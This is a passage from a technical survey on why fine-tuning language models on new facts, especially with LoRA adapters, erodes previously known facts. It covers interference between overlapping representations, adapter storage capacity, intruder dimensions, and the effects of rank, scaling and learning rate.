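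Kaplan and colleagues also made two intermediate sets by replacing one or two tokens of each invented name with pieces of identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's internal vectors for each set and its vectors for real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They then trained the model on 10,000 facts from each set.

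| Places in the new facts | Similarity to real cities (last layer) | Drop in held-out accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Names with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Names with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Invented names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The order is the same in both columns, and the similarities kept this order at every layer except the earliest. The group measured similarity before training, so a developer could in principle use it to identify new facts that are likely to do harm.

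Training also changed the model's internal representations. The group measured how far the vectors of held-out places in a middle layer turned from their original direction, using one minus the cosine similarity. This drift reached about 5% in the first epoch with both kinds of places, while the model was learning the question format. It then stayed there with identifiers but rose to about 11% with invented names. In the latter case, the similarities among the held-out places also changed, so their vectors had not simply moved together.

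### A memory model of interference

To explain why overlap matters, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model's knowledge as an associative memory, a single matrix that turns the subject of a question into an answer. Each subject $x$ has an internal vector $k_x$, called its key, and each possible answer $y$ has an output vector $u_y$. The memory is a sum with one term per stored fact:

$$W = \sum_{x} u_{f(x)}\,k_x^{\top},$$

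where $f(x)$ is the stored answer for $x$. Each term is a column multiplied by a row, like the product $BA$ in a rank-1 adapter. The score of answer $y$ for a question about $x$ is

$$s_y(x) = u_y^{\top} W k_x = \sum_{x'} \langle u_y, u_{f(x')}\rangle\,\langle k_{x'}, k_x\rangle,$$

and the model gives the answer with the highest score. The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which equals the cosine similarity if the vectors have length 1. If all keys were at right angles to each other, only the term for $x$ itself would be left, and the model would retrieve every fact cleanly. Real keys overlap, so every stored fact adds a little to the scores for every question.

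Now suppose the model trains on a new fact with subject $x_j$ and answer $a_j$. It converts its scores into probabilities $p_y$, and the loss is $-\log p_{a_j}$. The derivative of this loss with respect to the score $s_y$ is $p_y - 1$ for the correct answer and $p_y$ for any other. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ moves against that derivative and so changes the memory by

$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_{a_j} - \bar u_j)\,k_{x_j}^{\top}, \qquad \bar u_j = \sum_y p_y u_y.$$

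In words, the step adds the correct answer, subtracts the average of the answers the model currently expects, and stores the difference under the new subject's key. For an old subject $x_h$, the score of answer $y$ then changes by

$$\eta\,\langle k_{x_h}, k_{x_j}\rangle\,\bigl(\langle u_y, u_{a_j}\rangle - \langle u_y, \bar u_j\rangle\bigr).$$

The first dot product is the overlap between the two keys. The expression in parentheses, the answer term, does not depend on the old subject.

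Training the model on the fact that Bergadena is in Greece also shifts its answer about Milan towards Greece, in proportion to the overlap between the keys for Bergadena and Milan. The model starts giving the wrong country for Milan when another country's score exceeds Italy's.

A single step rarely does this. After $M$ new facts with many different answers, the pushes on Milan partly cancel, and what remains behaves like a random fluctuation. Its size depends on the sum of the squared overlaps, $S_h = \sum_j \langle k_{x_j}, k_{x_h}\rangle^2$. Let $m_h$ be the lead that the correct answer had over its closest rival before fine-tuning, and $d$ the number of entries in a key. Kaplan and colleagues arrive at the rule

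$$P(\text{forget } x_h) \approx g(z_h), \qquad z_h = \frac{m_h\sqrt{d}}{\eta\sqrt{S_h}},$$

where $g$ is some decreasing function. Forgetting becomes more likely with more new facts, greater overlap or a higher learning rate, and less likely if the old answer had a large lead. The last part fits the finding that MaybeKnown facts suffer more than HighlyKnown ones, because an answer the model gives only under some prompts presumably has a small lead.

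We can apply the rule to the measured overlaps. If each of 10,000 invented names has an overlap of 0.71 with an old key, then $S_h = 10{,}000 \times 0.71^2 = 5{,}041$, and its square root is 71. For 10,000 identifiers with an overlap of 0.45, $S_h$ is 2,025 and its square root is 45. The fluctuation is thus about 1.6 times as large with the names, whereas the measured forgetting was 4.9 times as large. The two ratios can differ because the rule doesn't specify $g$, so it predicts which set does more harm but not how much more.

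The rule can even rank training sets of different sizes in the wrong order. For a million identifiers, the square root is 450, more than six times the value for 10,000 invented names, so the rule ranks the identifiers as far more harmful. In the experiment, the identifiers caused a loss of at most 4 points, while the names caused a loss of 10.3. One possible reason is that much of the 0.45 comes from a component that the keys for all places share. Pushes through that component towards many different countries would largely cancel, so the overlap that matters would be much smaller.

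Kaplan and colleagues call their account qualitative and list its simplifications. For example, the derivation holds the keys fixed, although their measurements show that the keys drift. It also assumes that no two new facts have the same answer, but countries repeat as answers in the experiments.

In the model, $W$ can change in any direction, but a small LoRA adapter restricts how it can change. A rank-1 adapter's effect on an old key depends only on the single number $Ak_{x_h}$, so two subjects whose keys do not overlap could still interfere if both keys have a component along $A$. This follows from the LoRA formula but is still a conjecture about real models, since Kaplan and colleagues report the overlap experiments only for full fine-tuning.

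### Attention to the name in the question

Dang and colleagues looked for the cause in attention. At each position, attention gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to one. To answer "What major did Darreus Hsiao study?", the model has to use the name. If fine-tuning lowers the weight on the name, the rest of the question gains weight, and the answer depends less on who the question is about.

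The group invented 3,000 people and used 1,000 of them for the new facts. Qwen2.5-1.5B had already learned about the other 2,000 in earlier training, and the group used half of these as training examples and half for testing. During full fine-tuning, the group recorded how much weight the model placed on the person's name when it produced the first token of the answer, averaged over layers 12 to 24 of 28.

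As new facts replaced known ones in the training data for one attribute, such as birth year, the model's accuracy and its attention to the name fell together. Both fell faster when the researchers removed the remaining known examples of that attribute. The same relation appeared with real facts from EntityQuestions. Training on known facts instead raised attention to names.

To test whether the change in attention causes the errors, Dang and colleagues added a penalty for changing the outputs of the attention blocks. The model then lost much less accuracy on the attribute with the new facts and on real-world questions. But on the real-world questions, attention to the names fell further than without the penalty, so reduced attention to names cannot be the only cause of the damage. Such a penalty also keeps the whole model closer to its earlier state, which may explain some of the benefit.

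Their other main finding is that damage spreads to questions that share wording with the trained task. The group wrote reasoning tasks about the invented people, such as whether someone's birth year is an odd number. One task at a time, they replaced the people with unknown ones, then tested the model on known people with the same task and reworded versions of it. The table gives the average results over twelve tasks. Wording overlap is the share of tokens that the test question has in common with the trained task.

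| Test question compared with the trained task | Wording overlap | Drop in accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same task | 1.00 | 25.6 |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 0.97 | 18.8 |
| Similar wording, different meaning | 0.89 | 16.6 |
| Different wording, same meaning | 0.62 | 6.7 |
| Different wording, different meaning | 0.52 | 5.9 |

The model did almost as badly when asked whether the birth year is an even number, which changes the meaning but barely the wording, as it did with a light rephrasing. Most of the damage disappeared when the question kept its meaning but used quite different words, asking whether the year belongs to "the category of odd values". Wording also helps to explain why performance dropped more on plain questions about a person's attributes than on the other reasoning tasks, since those questions shared more of their tokens with the trained task.

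Dang and colleagues kept the type of name the same and changed the wording, while Kaplan and colleagues, in the experiment with invented places, kept the wording and changed the type of name. This difference may explain why their results seem to conflict, since the questions about identifiers did almost no harm despite having exactly the same wording as the questions about real cities. A model's internal vector for a question presumably reflects both the wording and the type of name, so a difference in either could reduce the overlap. If so, falling attention to the name and growing interference may be part of the same process, because a vector that contains less information about the name is harder to distinguish from the vectors for other questions.

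### Popular answers and distant facts

The work described so far used full fine-tuning. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used LoRA and asked which of the facts a model already knows are most at risk. They built FACTPROP, a graph of 432,562 facts about 100,015 entities. They generated the facts with a language model and kept those they could confirm in Wikidata. Each fact links its subject to its answer, so two facts are neighbours if they share an entity.

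The group taught models false facts, for example that the capital of France is Lyon. For each false fact, they wrote 150 question-answer pairs and mixed in 500 unrelated ones to limit side effects. They trained rank-20 adapters on the attention query and value matrices of four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 31 billion parameters. Then they retested facts between one and five links away from the false one. The flip rate is the share of previously correct answers that became wrong.

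About 36% of roughly 139,000 retested answers flipped, with rates ranging from 21% in Gemma-4-31B-it to 52% in Qwen3.5-9B. A separate analysis of 30 updates to Qwen3.5-9B gave even higher rates.

| Distance from the false fact | 1 link | 2 links | 3 links | 4 links | 5 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate, Qwen3.5-9B | 94% | 80% | 79% | 76% | 75% |

Zhang and colleagues describe this as errors propagating through connected knowledge. But beyond the first link, the error rate hardly falls with distance, which looks more like general damage. They checked for this with 50 unrelated questions but do not report the score. Another of their tests suggests the damage was considerable. After training on 100 false facts from the CounterFact collection, Qwen3.5-9B failed 90% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, and Gemma-4-31B-it failed 77%, although these questions shared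 no entity with the false facts. The scoring required an exact match with the answer or one of its aliases, so a correct answer in a new style would count as wrong.

Zhang and colleagues' main finding is that facts with popular answers flipped more often than facts with rare ones in all four models. They define an answer's popularity as the number of facts in the graph that lead to it, and the United States has the highest count. This measure correlates moderately with how often Wikipedia articles mention an entity (0.41) and weakly with visits to its page (0.26). General damage alone would not make facts with popular answers flip more often, but the type of question might, because some relations, such as the country a company comes from, mostly have popular answers. The group acknowledges that they have not separated the effect of popularity from that of question type.

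They also conclude that a false update to a popular fact does wider damage than one to a rare fact, but the evidence for this is weaker. They found this pattern most clearly in Qwen3.5-9B, but in the 30 updates to that model, 85% of answers flipped after updates to rare facts and 81% after updates to popular ones.

The memory model may explain why popular answers are vulnerable. Each training step subtracts the average of the answers the model currently predicts. For an unfamiliar subject, the model often predicts common answers, so training lowers the scores of those answers for every subject with an overlapping key. If the answer to an old fact is the United States, that answer would lose some of its lead at each such step. Zhang and colleagues instead suggest that popular facts share more of the model's retrieval pathways. In the three models they examined, updates to popular facts changed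 attention to directly linked entities more than updates to rare facts did, but the results for more distantly linked entities were mixed.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether similar names explain the flips, which seems to bear on the overlap result. They scored the spelling similarity between the name in each false fact and the name in the retested fact from 0 to 1. The retested fact flipped in 64% of pairs scoring above 0.8 and about 35% of pairs scoring below 0.4, but pairs above 0.8 made up less than 1% of the total. The correlation between spelling similarity and flipping was 0.05 across all pairs and close to zero among facts at the same distance from the same update.

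This is compatible with the experiment on invented places. "Bergadena" and "Milan" share few letters, so they score as dissimilar on a spelling measure, but the model may represent both as cities. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Kaplan and colleagues measured the similarity of internal vectors. The low correlation shows that confusion between similarly spelled names causes few of the flips, but similarity between internal vectors might still predict them.

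### Erased or only harder to recall

Switching off a LoRA adapter brings back every old answer. While the adapter is on, a fact may be unrecoverable, or the model may still produce it under some other prompt, and this difference matters to users. Kaplan and colleagues point to research on hidden knowledge, meaning facts that a model encodes internally but fails to give as answers, and allow that interference may block recall of a fact without removing it.

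Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) give direct evidence for this from LoRA in *Knowing but Not Saying*, though they trained adapters on multiple-choice medical exam questions with explanations, not on new facts as such. Llama-3.1-8B's exact-match score on TriviaQA fell from 65% to 44%. On a subset of questions that they also rewrote as multiple choice, the open-answer score fell from 63% to 44%, while the multiple-choice score barely changed.

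Chen and colleagues then examined 300 questions that only the original model had answered correctly. In 77% of these cases, the fine-tuned model's answer was too long or in the wrong format. A prompt with four solved examples recovered 90% of the lost answers. This is a clear case of knowledge surviving fine-tuning, but strict scoring caused much of the measured loss. Multiple-choice questions are also easier because the model only has to recognize the answer, not produce it.

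The same explanation does not fit well for the 409 HighlyKnown facts that Pletenev and colleagues' model lost completely after training on ten new facts, because their test prompts already included solved examples and their scoring was more lenient than an exact match. Those facts were either gone from the adapted model or much harder to retrieve than those in the medical experiment.

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) call a loss of performance without a loss of knowledge "spurious forgetting". They trained a small model from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then taught it facts about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% in the first 150 training steps. They then briefly retrained copies of the model on half of the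 old questions and tested them on the other half, which concerned different facts. Copies taken after those 150 steps got nearly 100% right, and copies taken at the end of training got 96%. The model had kept almost all of the facts but had lost the ability to use them in answers.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) proposes a mechanism for this, also treating knowledge as an associative memory. In its model, all keys share a common component. When the answers to the new facts come from one part of the vocabulary, every training step pushes in roughly the same direction, and the common component passes this push on to all the old facts, so their vectors move together. The vectors keep their positions relative to one another, but the new answers outscore the old ones, and recall collapses.

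Recall of the old facts can return as training continues on the new facts alone. The network rescales its internal vectors to a fixed length, so a large common shift leaves less room for the part of each vector specific to an individual fact. Once the model has learned those parts for the new facts, the shift interferes with them, and training reverses it. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact accumulate, causing a slower loss of recall that does not reverse.

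Palit and colleagues tested this on OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model with one billion parameters, by fine-tuning all the weight matrices in its transformer blocks. When the new facts randomly paired invented people with real companies, places and languages, recall of old facts collapsed, recovered and then slowly declined. When the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, recall of old facts never recovered during training. The researchers attribute the difference to the fact that a product's identity gives some indication of what kind of company makes it, so the common shift stays useful.

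They then subtracted from each weight update its strongest direction, the rank-1 matrix that accounts for most of the change. This restored most of the old facts in both cases, while subtracting a random rank-1 matrix of the same size had no effect. The edit also removed some of the new facts, but at equal accuracy on the new facts, the edited model recalled more old facts than the unedited model.

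Whether a loss is reversible depends partly on how the old answers relate to the new ones. In the simulations, old facts whose answers came from the same part of the vocabulary as the new ones did not collapse but eroded steadily, and removing the common shift hardly helped them. The invented places of Kaplan and colleagues fit this case, since the old and new answers were all countries. The vectors of the held-out places also moved relative to one another, which a common shift alone would not cause. The 39 points lost may therefore be mostly real erosion, although the group did not try to recover the facts.

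A model seems to lose access to old knowledge long before the knowledge itself erodes. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained small transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the other rules but could still interpret them for orders of magnitude more training steps. The time until a model stopped using a rule was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the time until it lost its internal representation of the rule was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. They saw a similar separation in a model trained on two languages and fine-tuned on one, but did not study factual knowledge.

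If the same relation holds for facts, a low learning rate would protect stored knowledge more than it protects the model's answers. It is less clear how the repair by Palit and colleagues would apply to small adapters. A rank-1 adapter changes each matrix in a single direction, so subtracting the strongest direction would remove the whole adapter and every new fact in it.

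## How much a low-rank adapter can store, and whether its size limits forgetting

The experiment with a million random identifiers is evidence that a shortage of storage doesn't cause the damage, but Kaplan and colleagues trained all 1.5 billion of the model's weights. A LoRA adapter has far fewer weights for storing new facts, so a shortage could still cause damage in LoRA fine-tuning. Whether it does depends on how much an adapter can hold and how much room a set of facts takes up.

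### Measuring storage in bits

Tan and colleagues measured the capacity of adapters by training them to memorize sequences of random tokens. Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn independently from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries 11 bits ($2^{11} = 2{,}048$), so a sequence contains $64 \times 11 = 704$ bits. Random tokens have no grammar or recurring phrases, so a model can predict a sequence better than chance only if it stored something about that sequence during training.

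A model that gives a sequence $x$ the probability $p(x)$ can encode it in $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits. The number of memorized bits is the saving compared with 704:

$$m(x) = \max\bigl(0,\; 704 + \log_2 p(x)\bigr).$$

For example, if the adapted model gives a sequence the probability $2^{-100}$, it has memorized 604 of the 704 bits. On random sequences outside the training data, the adapted models scored below 0.25 bits each, so the measure does not reflect general skill at predicting random tokens.

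To find the capacity, the group increased the number of sequences until the total memorized bits stopped growing. A rank-5 adapter with 38,400 parameters stored 109,000 bits from 436 sequences, 118,000 from 872 and 121,000 from 1,744, although the largest set contained more than 1.2 million bits. The table gives results for a small model with 2.2 million parameters, after 256,000 training steps.

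| What training could change | Trainable parameters | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| All weights (full fine-tuning) | 2,215,488 | 3.95 |
| Rank-16 adapter, all matrices | 196,608 | 3.40 |
| Rank-5 adapter, MLP only | 38,400 | 3.06 |
| Rank-3 adapter, all matrices | 36,864 | 2.99 |
| Rank-1 adapter, all matrices | 12,288 | 2.39 |
| Rank-8 adapter, attention only | 36,864 | 2.03 |

At nearly equal size, the MLP adapter stored about 50% more than the attention adapter. The gap was wider on Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the MLP adapter stored 2.27 bits per parameter and the attention adapter stored 0.53. Tan and colleagues suggest this is because an MLP adapter directly changes the vector from which the model predicts the next token, while an attention adapter can change it only through averages over earlier tokens.

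The frozen model's knowledge adds little to an adapter's capacity. An adapter on a randomly initialized model stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the model's output scores were too small to make any token likely. Adding a single trainable number that multiplied the scores raised this to 3.23 bits. With the same addition, an adapter on a model pretrained on Wikipedia text stored 2.96 bits per parameter.

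Capacity per parameter also rose with rank, so a rank-16 adapter held more than 16 times as much as a rank-1 adapter. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) likewise reports that higher-rank adapters store more before they saturate, but adds that the highest rank can waste parameters. The findings are compatible because Tan and colleagues deliberately gave each adapter more than it could hold, whereas an adapter with less to learn would leave some of its capacity unused.

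The largest models in these tests were much smaller than the ones developers usually adapt. Rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B stored between 2.0 and 2.5 bits per parameter. These figures are lower bounds because they were still rising when training ended.

### An estimate for 3,000 facts

Pletenev and colleagues found that a rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned all of 500 new facts and 98% of 3,000 when trained on those facts alone. The run with 100 facts also reached only 98%, so the shortfall at 3,000 is not a sign that the adapter was running out of capacity. They attribute it to too few epochs. The share of new facts learned dropped much further, to 48%, only when they mixed in ten known facts for each new one.

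The adapter had 1,769,472 parameters and could hold about 3.5 million bits at 2 bits per parameter. If each answer is equally likely to be any of the 48,136 different answers that the original model gave across the test runs, storing one answer takes $\log_2 48{,}136 \approx 15.6$ bits. Storing 3,000 answers then takes about 47,000 bits, or 1.3% of the capacity. The ten facts that made the model lose 15% of its HighlyKnown answers take 156 bits.

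This estimate depends on several assumptions:

- **The 2 bits per parameter carry over to an 8-billion-parameter model.** Tan and colleagues did not test a model of that size. Their rank-1 MLP adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter.
- **Short training does not lower the capacity much.** With 3,000 facts, ten epochs come to about 1,880 updates, compared with 16,000 or more for the readings above. But after only 2,000 updates, though with larger batches, a rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B had already stored about 1.6 bits per parameter.
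- **An answer costs about 16 bits.** Unusual names may cost more, because the model has to spell them out token by token. At 100 bits per answer, the 3,000 facts would still fill only about 8% of the adapter.
- **The adapter stores only the answers.** It must also tell the trained questions from the rest if it is to leave the others alone. Marking 3,000 of the 21,036 test questions takes about 12,000 more bits, which brings the total to under 2% of capacity.

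None of these assumptions could be wrong by enough to fill the adapter with ten facts, or probably even with 3,000.

Too little repetition is likely to limit what an adapter learns long before the adapter's size does. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues hid random eight-digit numbers, each containing 26.4 bits of information, in the training data of a rank-4 adapter with 2.2 million parameters. The adapter had room for all the numbers, but it stored only 4.5 bits of a number after three exposures, 18.9 bits after 12 and 23.8 bits after 48.

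A full adapter should have trouble learning new material before it causes forgetting, because the old facts are in the frozen weights and new facts do not need to push them out of the adapter. Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) observed this in *LoRA Without Regret*, where they trained adapters with ranks from 1 to 512 on large instruction and reasoning datasets. The adapters learned equally fast at first, but those of lower rank slowed down after a number of steps that depended on the rank.

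### Why a nearly empty adapter can still do damage

An adapter may have plenty of room and still be unable to change one answer without changing others. The first training step shows why. Suppose the model trains on a question whose vector at some layer is $x_0$, and the loss would fall if the layer's output moved in the direction $g$. Under plain gradient descent, full fine-tuning changes the output for any other question $x$ in proportion to the overlap $\langle x_0, x\rangle$, as in the memory model of interference. In a LoRA adapter, $B$ starts at zero, so only $B$ changes in the first step. If $a_1, \dots, a_r$ are the random rows of $A$, the output for $x$ changes in proportion to

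$$g\cdot\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\langle a_i, x_0\rangle\langle a_i, x\rangle.$$

With a very high rank, this average approaches a multiple of $\langle x_0, x\rangle$, and the adapter is as selective as full fine-tuning. At rank 1 the average has only one term, so the change for an unrelated question is the product of two random numbers. For vectors of equal length, it is typically about as large as the change for the trained question. At rank 16 it shrinks to about a quarter of the change for the trained question, and at rank 64 to about an eighth.

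The calculation describes only a tendency at the start of training, because later steps also change $A$, which can make the adapter more selective, and real training uses more complicated optimizers. It is consistent with the broad damage in the rank-1 run on ten facts that lasted only about ten steps, but no one has tested whether it explains that damage. The calculation also separates the number of bits an adapter can store from the number of directions in which it can distinguish inputs, both of which could be called its size.

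### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

The idea that LoRA protects old abilities goes back to Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained LLaMA-2-7B on programming and mathematics, using both raw text and instructions with answers. They measured forgetting by the average score on three unrelated tests of common sense and school science.

| Training data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | LoRA rank |
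|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 0.545 | 0.617 | 256 |
| Code, instructions | 0.414 | 0.509 | 64 |
| Mathematics, raw text | 0.613 | 0.616 | 256 |
| Mathematics, instructions | 0.559 | 0.567 | 256 |

LoRA had a clear advantage on code and almost none on mathematics.

Limited capacity partly explains the "learns less" half of the title. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that ordinary training text contains at most about one bit of new information per token, so the 20 billion tokens of raw code could contain up to 20 billion bits. A rank-256 adapter on all matrices of Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, has 0.7 billion parameters and could hold about 1.4 billion bits at 2 bits per parameter. A dataset that large can exceed an adapter's capacity, whereas a few thousand facts would use only a small fraction of it.

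On smaller datasets, Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning, provided that the adapters cover all layers, especially the MLP layers, and that the learning rate is right. Across 14 Llama and Qwen models, the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning. The experiments did not measure forgetting, so they challenge only the first claim in the title of Biderman and colleagues' paper, "LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less". But if LoRA forgot less only because it learned less, it should forget as much as full fine-tuning when both methods learn equally well.

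LoRA has a smaller advantage when the model is trained on new facts. In the comparison by Kaplan and colleagues, both methods learned the new facts equally well, but LoRA reduced the roughly 15-point loss on held-out known facts by 3.4 points at rank 16 and 5.4 points at rank 64.

LoRA's small advantage may come partly from gentler training. Kaplan and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005 for every run in this comparison, but by Thinking Machines Lab's rule of thumb, LoRA needs about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning. The adapters did learn more slowly. The spillover calculation cannot explain the overall order, because it would make full fine-tuning the least harmful method. It does fit the better result at rank 64 than at rank 16. With one run reported per rank, a two-point difference is weak evidence either way.

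*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) shows that comparisons between LoRA and full fine-tuning depend heavily on the learning rate. When each method uses only the rate at which it learns best, LoRA learns less and forgets less, as Biderman and colleagues reported. But full fine-tuning can also learn less and forget less at a lower rate. Across a range of rates, some fully fine-tuned model always learns more and forgets less than LoRA. Full fine-tuning in these experiments used the same optimizer as pretraining, which, according to the paper's title, reduces forgetting.

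LoRA still causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning in some comparisons where both reach the same accuracy. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, trained RoBERTa-base, a small model that classifies text, on six tasks. The two methods reached the same accuracy, but LoRA did less harm to the model's ability to predict its original training text. At high learning rates, however, LoRA caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning.

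LoRA's advantage over full fine-tuning also reversed when the group trained the model on six tasks one after another, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. LoRA lost performance on earlier tasks faster, and the lowest ranks lost the most. This is a reason for developers who add new facts every month to keep adapters separate instead of merging each one.

### Intruder dimensions

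Shuttleworth and colleagues traced much of LoRA's forgetting to a particular change in the weight matrices. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top},$$

in which the vectors $u_i$ are at right angles to one another, as are the vectors $v_i$. This is the singular value decomposition. Each piece responds to inputs along $v_i$ and produces output along $u_i$, and its singular value $\sigma_i$ gives its strength. The strongest pieces have the most influence on what the matrix does.

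The group compared the strongest pieces before and after training. Full fine-tuning altered the existing ones slightly. LoRA added strong new pieces whose directions resembled none of the original ones, which the group called intruder dimensions. A singular vector of the tuned matrix counts as an intruder if its cosine similarity to every original singular vector is below a chosen threshold. A vector can easily meet this condition in a space with thousands of dimensions. For example, one that mixes 4,096 original directions equally has a similarity of only 1/64 to each.

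To test whether intruders cause forgetting, the researchers weakened the strongest one in each matrix and left the rest of the update alone. In LLaMA-2-7B trained on mathematics with a rank-256 adapter, reducing these intruders to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered task accuracy by 0.1%. Weakening original pieces of similar strength increased forgetting. This is good evidence of a causal effect, but two thirds of the forgetting remained in that example. The researchers measured forgetting by how well the model predicted ordinary text, which may not track the loss of specific facts.

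Intruders cannot be the general cause of forgetting, because full fine-tuning produces almost none and still causes forgetting. *The Intruder Threshold* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) explains why LoRA produces more of them. In its experiments on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning spread its update over more than 300 directions, none of which was strong enough to stand out from the original matrix. LoRA must fit its update into at most $r$ directions, so each can become much stronger.

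Xie and Alanwar also derived how strong a direction must be to become an intruder. For a square matrix with $p$ singular values, the threshold is

$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{\varphi(z_0)}, \qquad \varphi(z) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\frac{z}{z^2-\sigma_i^2},$$

where $z_0$ is a value slightly above the largest singular value. Matrices that are not square need an additional term. If many singular values lie close to the largest, the denominators are small, $\varphi$ is large, and even a weak update produces an intruder. If only a few are that large, the matrix resists. The strength of the adapter's strongest direction is $\frac{\alpha}{r}\sigma_1(BA)$, where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value of the product, and an intruder should appear when it exceeds $\bar\theta$. Computing the threshold requires only the pretrained weights, so a developer can do it before any training.

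They tested the formula on 18 adapters for seven models, mostly trained on mathematics. They strengthened or weakened each adapter to find the strength at which intruders appeared in each matrix. The formula predicted this threshold to within a factor of two for 82% of matrices, but assigning every matrix in an adapter the median measured threshold gives 83%. However, the formula also distinguished matrices that had intruders from those that did not, with an AUROC of 0.89, which a single value cannot do. In trained adapters, intruders typically appeared at somewhat lower strengths than the formula predicts.

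Models differed greatly in how easily they acquired intruders. With the same training settings and rank 256, intruders appeared in 91% of the adapted matrices in Mistral-7B, 8% to 17% of those in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and none in OLMo-2-7B. Mistral lost 9.2 points on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, while OLMo-2's score did not drop. Forgetting in one model may therefore not predict forgetting in another well, even when the adapters have the same size.

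In a further test, the researchers amplified only the matrices that the formula placed above the threshold, or only those below it, by the same total amount. They then measured perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions get worse, on Wikipedia text. Amplifying the matrices above the threshold raised Mistral's perplexity from 4.9 to 9,340, while amplifying those below it raised it to 39. On Qwen and Llama, the damage differed between the two cases by a factor of only about 1.5. The location of an update can matter as much as its size, though Mistral is an extreme case.

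### Rank, scale, learning rate and training time

Studies disagree about whether a higher rank makes forgetting worse. Biderman and colleagues found that it does. *Take Only What You Need* (2024) found the same for training on successive tasks, in experiments that included an image encoder, and recommends a moderately small rank as the best compromise. In the QLoRA experiment on city maps, a rank-64 adapter did far more damage than a rank-8 one. However, *Controlled Low-Rank Adaptation with Subspace Regularization for Continued Training* (2024) reports that lowering the rank from 32 to 16 or 8 did not reduce how far the update moved a layer's outputs. On facts, Kaplan and colleagues found slightly less forgetting at the higher rank.

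Some of this disagreement may come from the scale $\alpha$. An adapter's update is a sum of $r$ rank-1 terms multiplied by $\alpha/r$. Thinking Machines Lab points out that all of these terms have the same expected value, $E$, after the first training step, so the expected first update is

$$\frac{\alpha}{r}\cdot rE = \alpha E.$$

If $\alpha$ stays fixed, the expected first update does not depend on the rank, and adapters of different ranks start learning at almost the same speed. Many researchers instead set $\alpha = 2r$, which makes the expected first update grow in proportion to the rank. At the same learning rate, a rank-256 adapter then starts with steps 16 times as large as those of a rank-16 adapter. Biderman and colleagues used this setting, as did Xie and Alanwar. When higher ranks lead to more forgetting in such experiments, the cause may be the larger steps rather than the additional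 parameters.

Experiments with artificial updates support this distinction. When Xie and Alanwar spread an update over 16 random directions instead of one, its total size had to be three times as large to produce intruders. Higher rank by itself should therefore make intruders less likely. But when Xie and Alanwar trained adapters on Mistral with $\alpha = 2r$, raising the rank from 8 to 256 increased the share of matrices with intruders from 49% to 91%. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that intruders disappeared from a LLaMA-2 adapter at rank 2,048.

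Keeping $\alpha$ small does not reliably reduce forgetting. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared models trained with $\alpha = 2r$ to models with $\alpha$ fixed at 8 for every rank. Both did equally well on the training task, but the models with $\alpha = 8$ had more intruders and forgot more. Their updates were also concentrated in fewer directions, presumably because the adapters made up for the smaller multiplier by growing stronger along those directions.

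The chosen rank is only an upper limit on the number of directions an adapter uses. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) measures the effective rank of trained updates, which weights each direction by its share of the update. The effective rank was usually far below the chosen rank, and adapters with a higher chosen rank used a smaller fraction of it. *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* reports a similar gap and attributes it to difficulties in optimization. A rank-64 adapter may therefore behave much like one of lower rank, which would make any comparison between them less informative.

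The effect of the learning rate is clearer. Xie and Alanwar halved Mistral's learning rate from 0.0002 to 0.0001 and kept the rank at 256. The increase in perplexity fell from 4.71 to 1.12, and the share of matrices past the threshold fell from 91% to 27%. The model's score on grade-school mathematics, the training task, rose slightly from 64.6% to 68.8%. Halving the rate barely helped Qwen, because it had forgotten little at the original rate. Shuttleworth and colleagues also saw more intruders and more forgetting at higher rates.

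In the RoBERTa experiments, intruders and forgetting kept increasing as training continued, even after accuracy on the task had levelled off. Biderman and colleagues likewise found that forgetting tended to worsen with training time. In the rank-1 experiment on facts, the runs with more facts also took more steps, so the results do not show how much of the loss at 3,000 facts came from the facts themselves and how much from the longer training.

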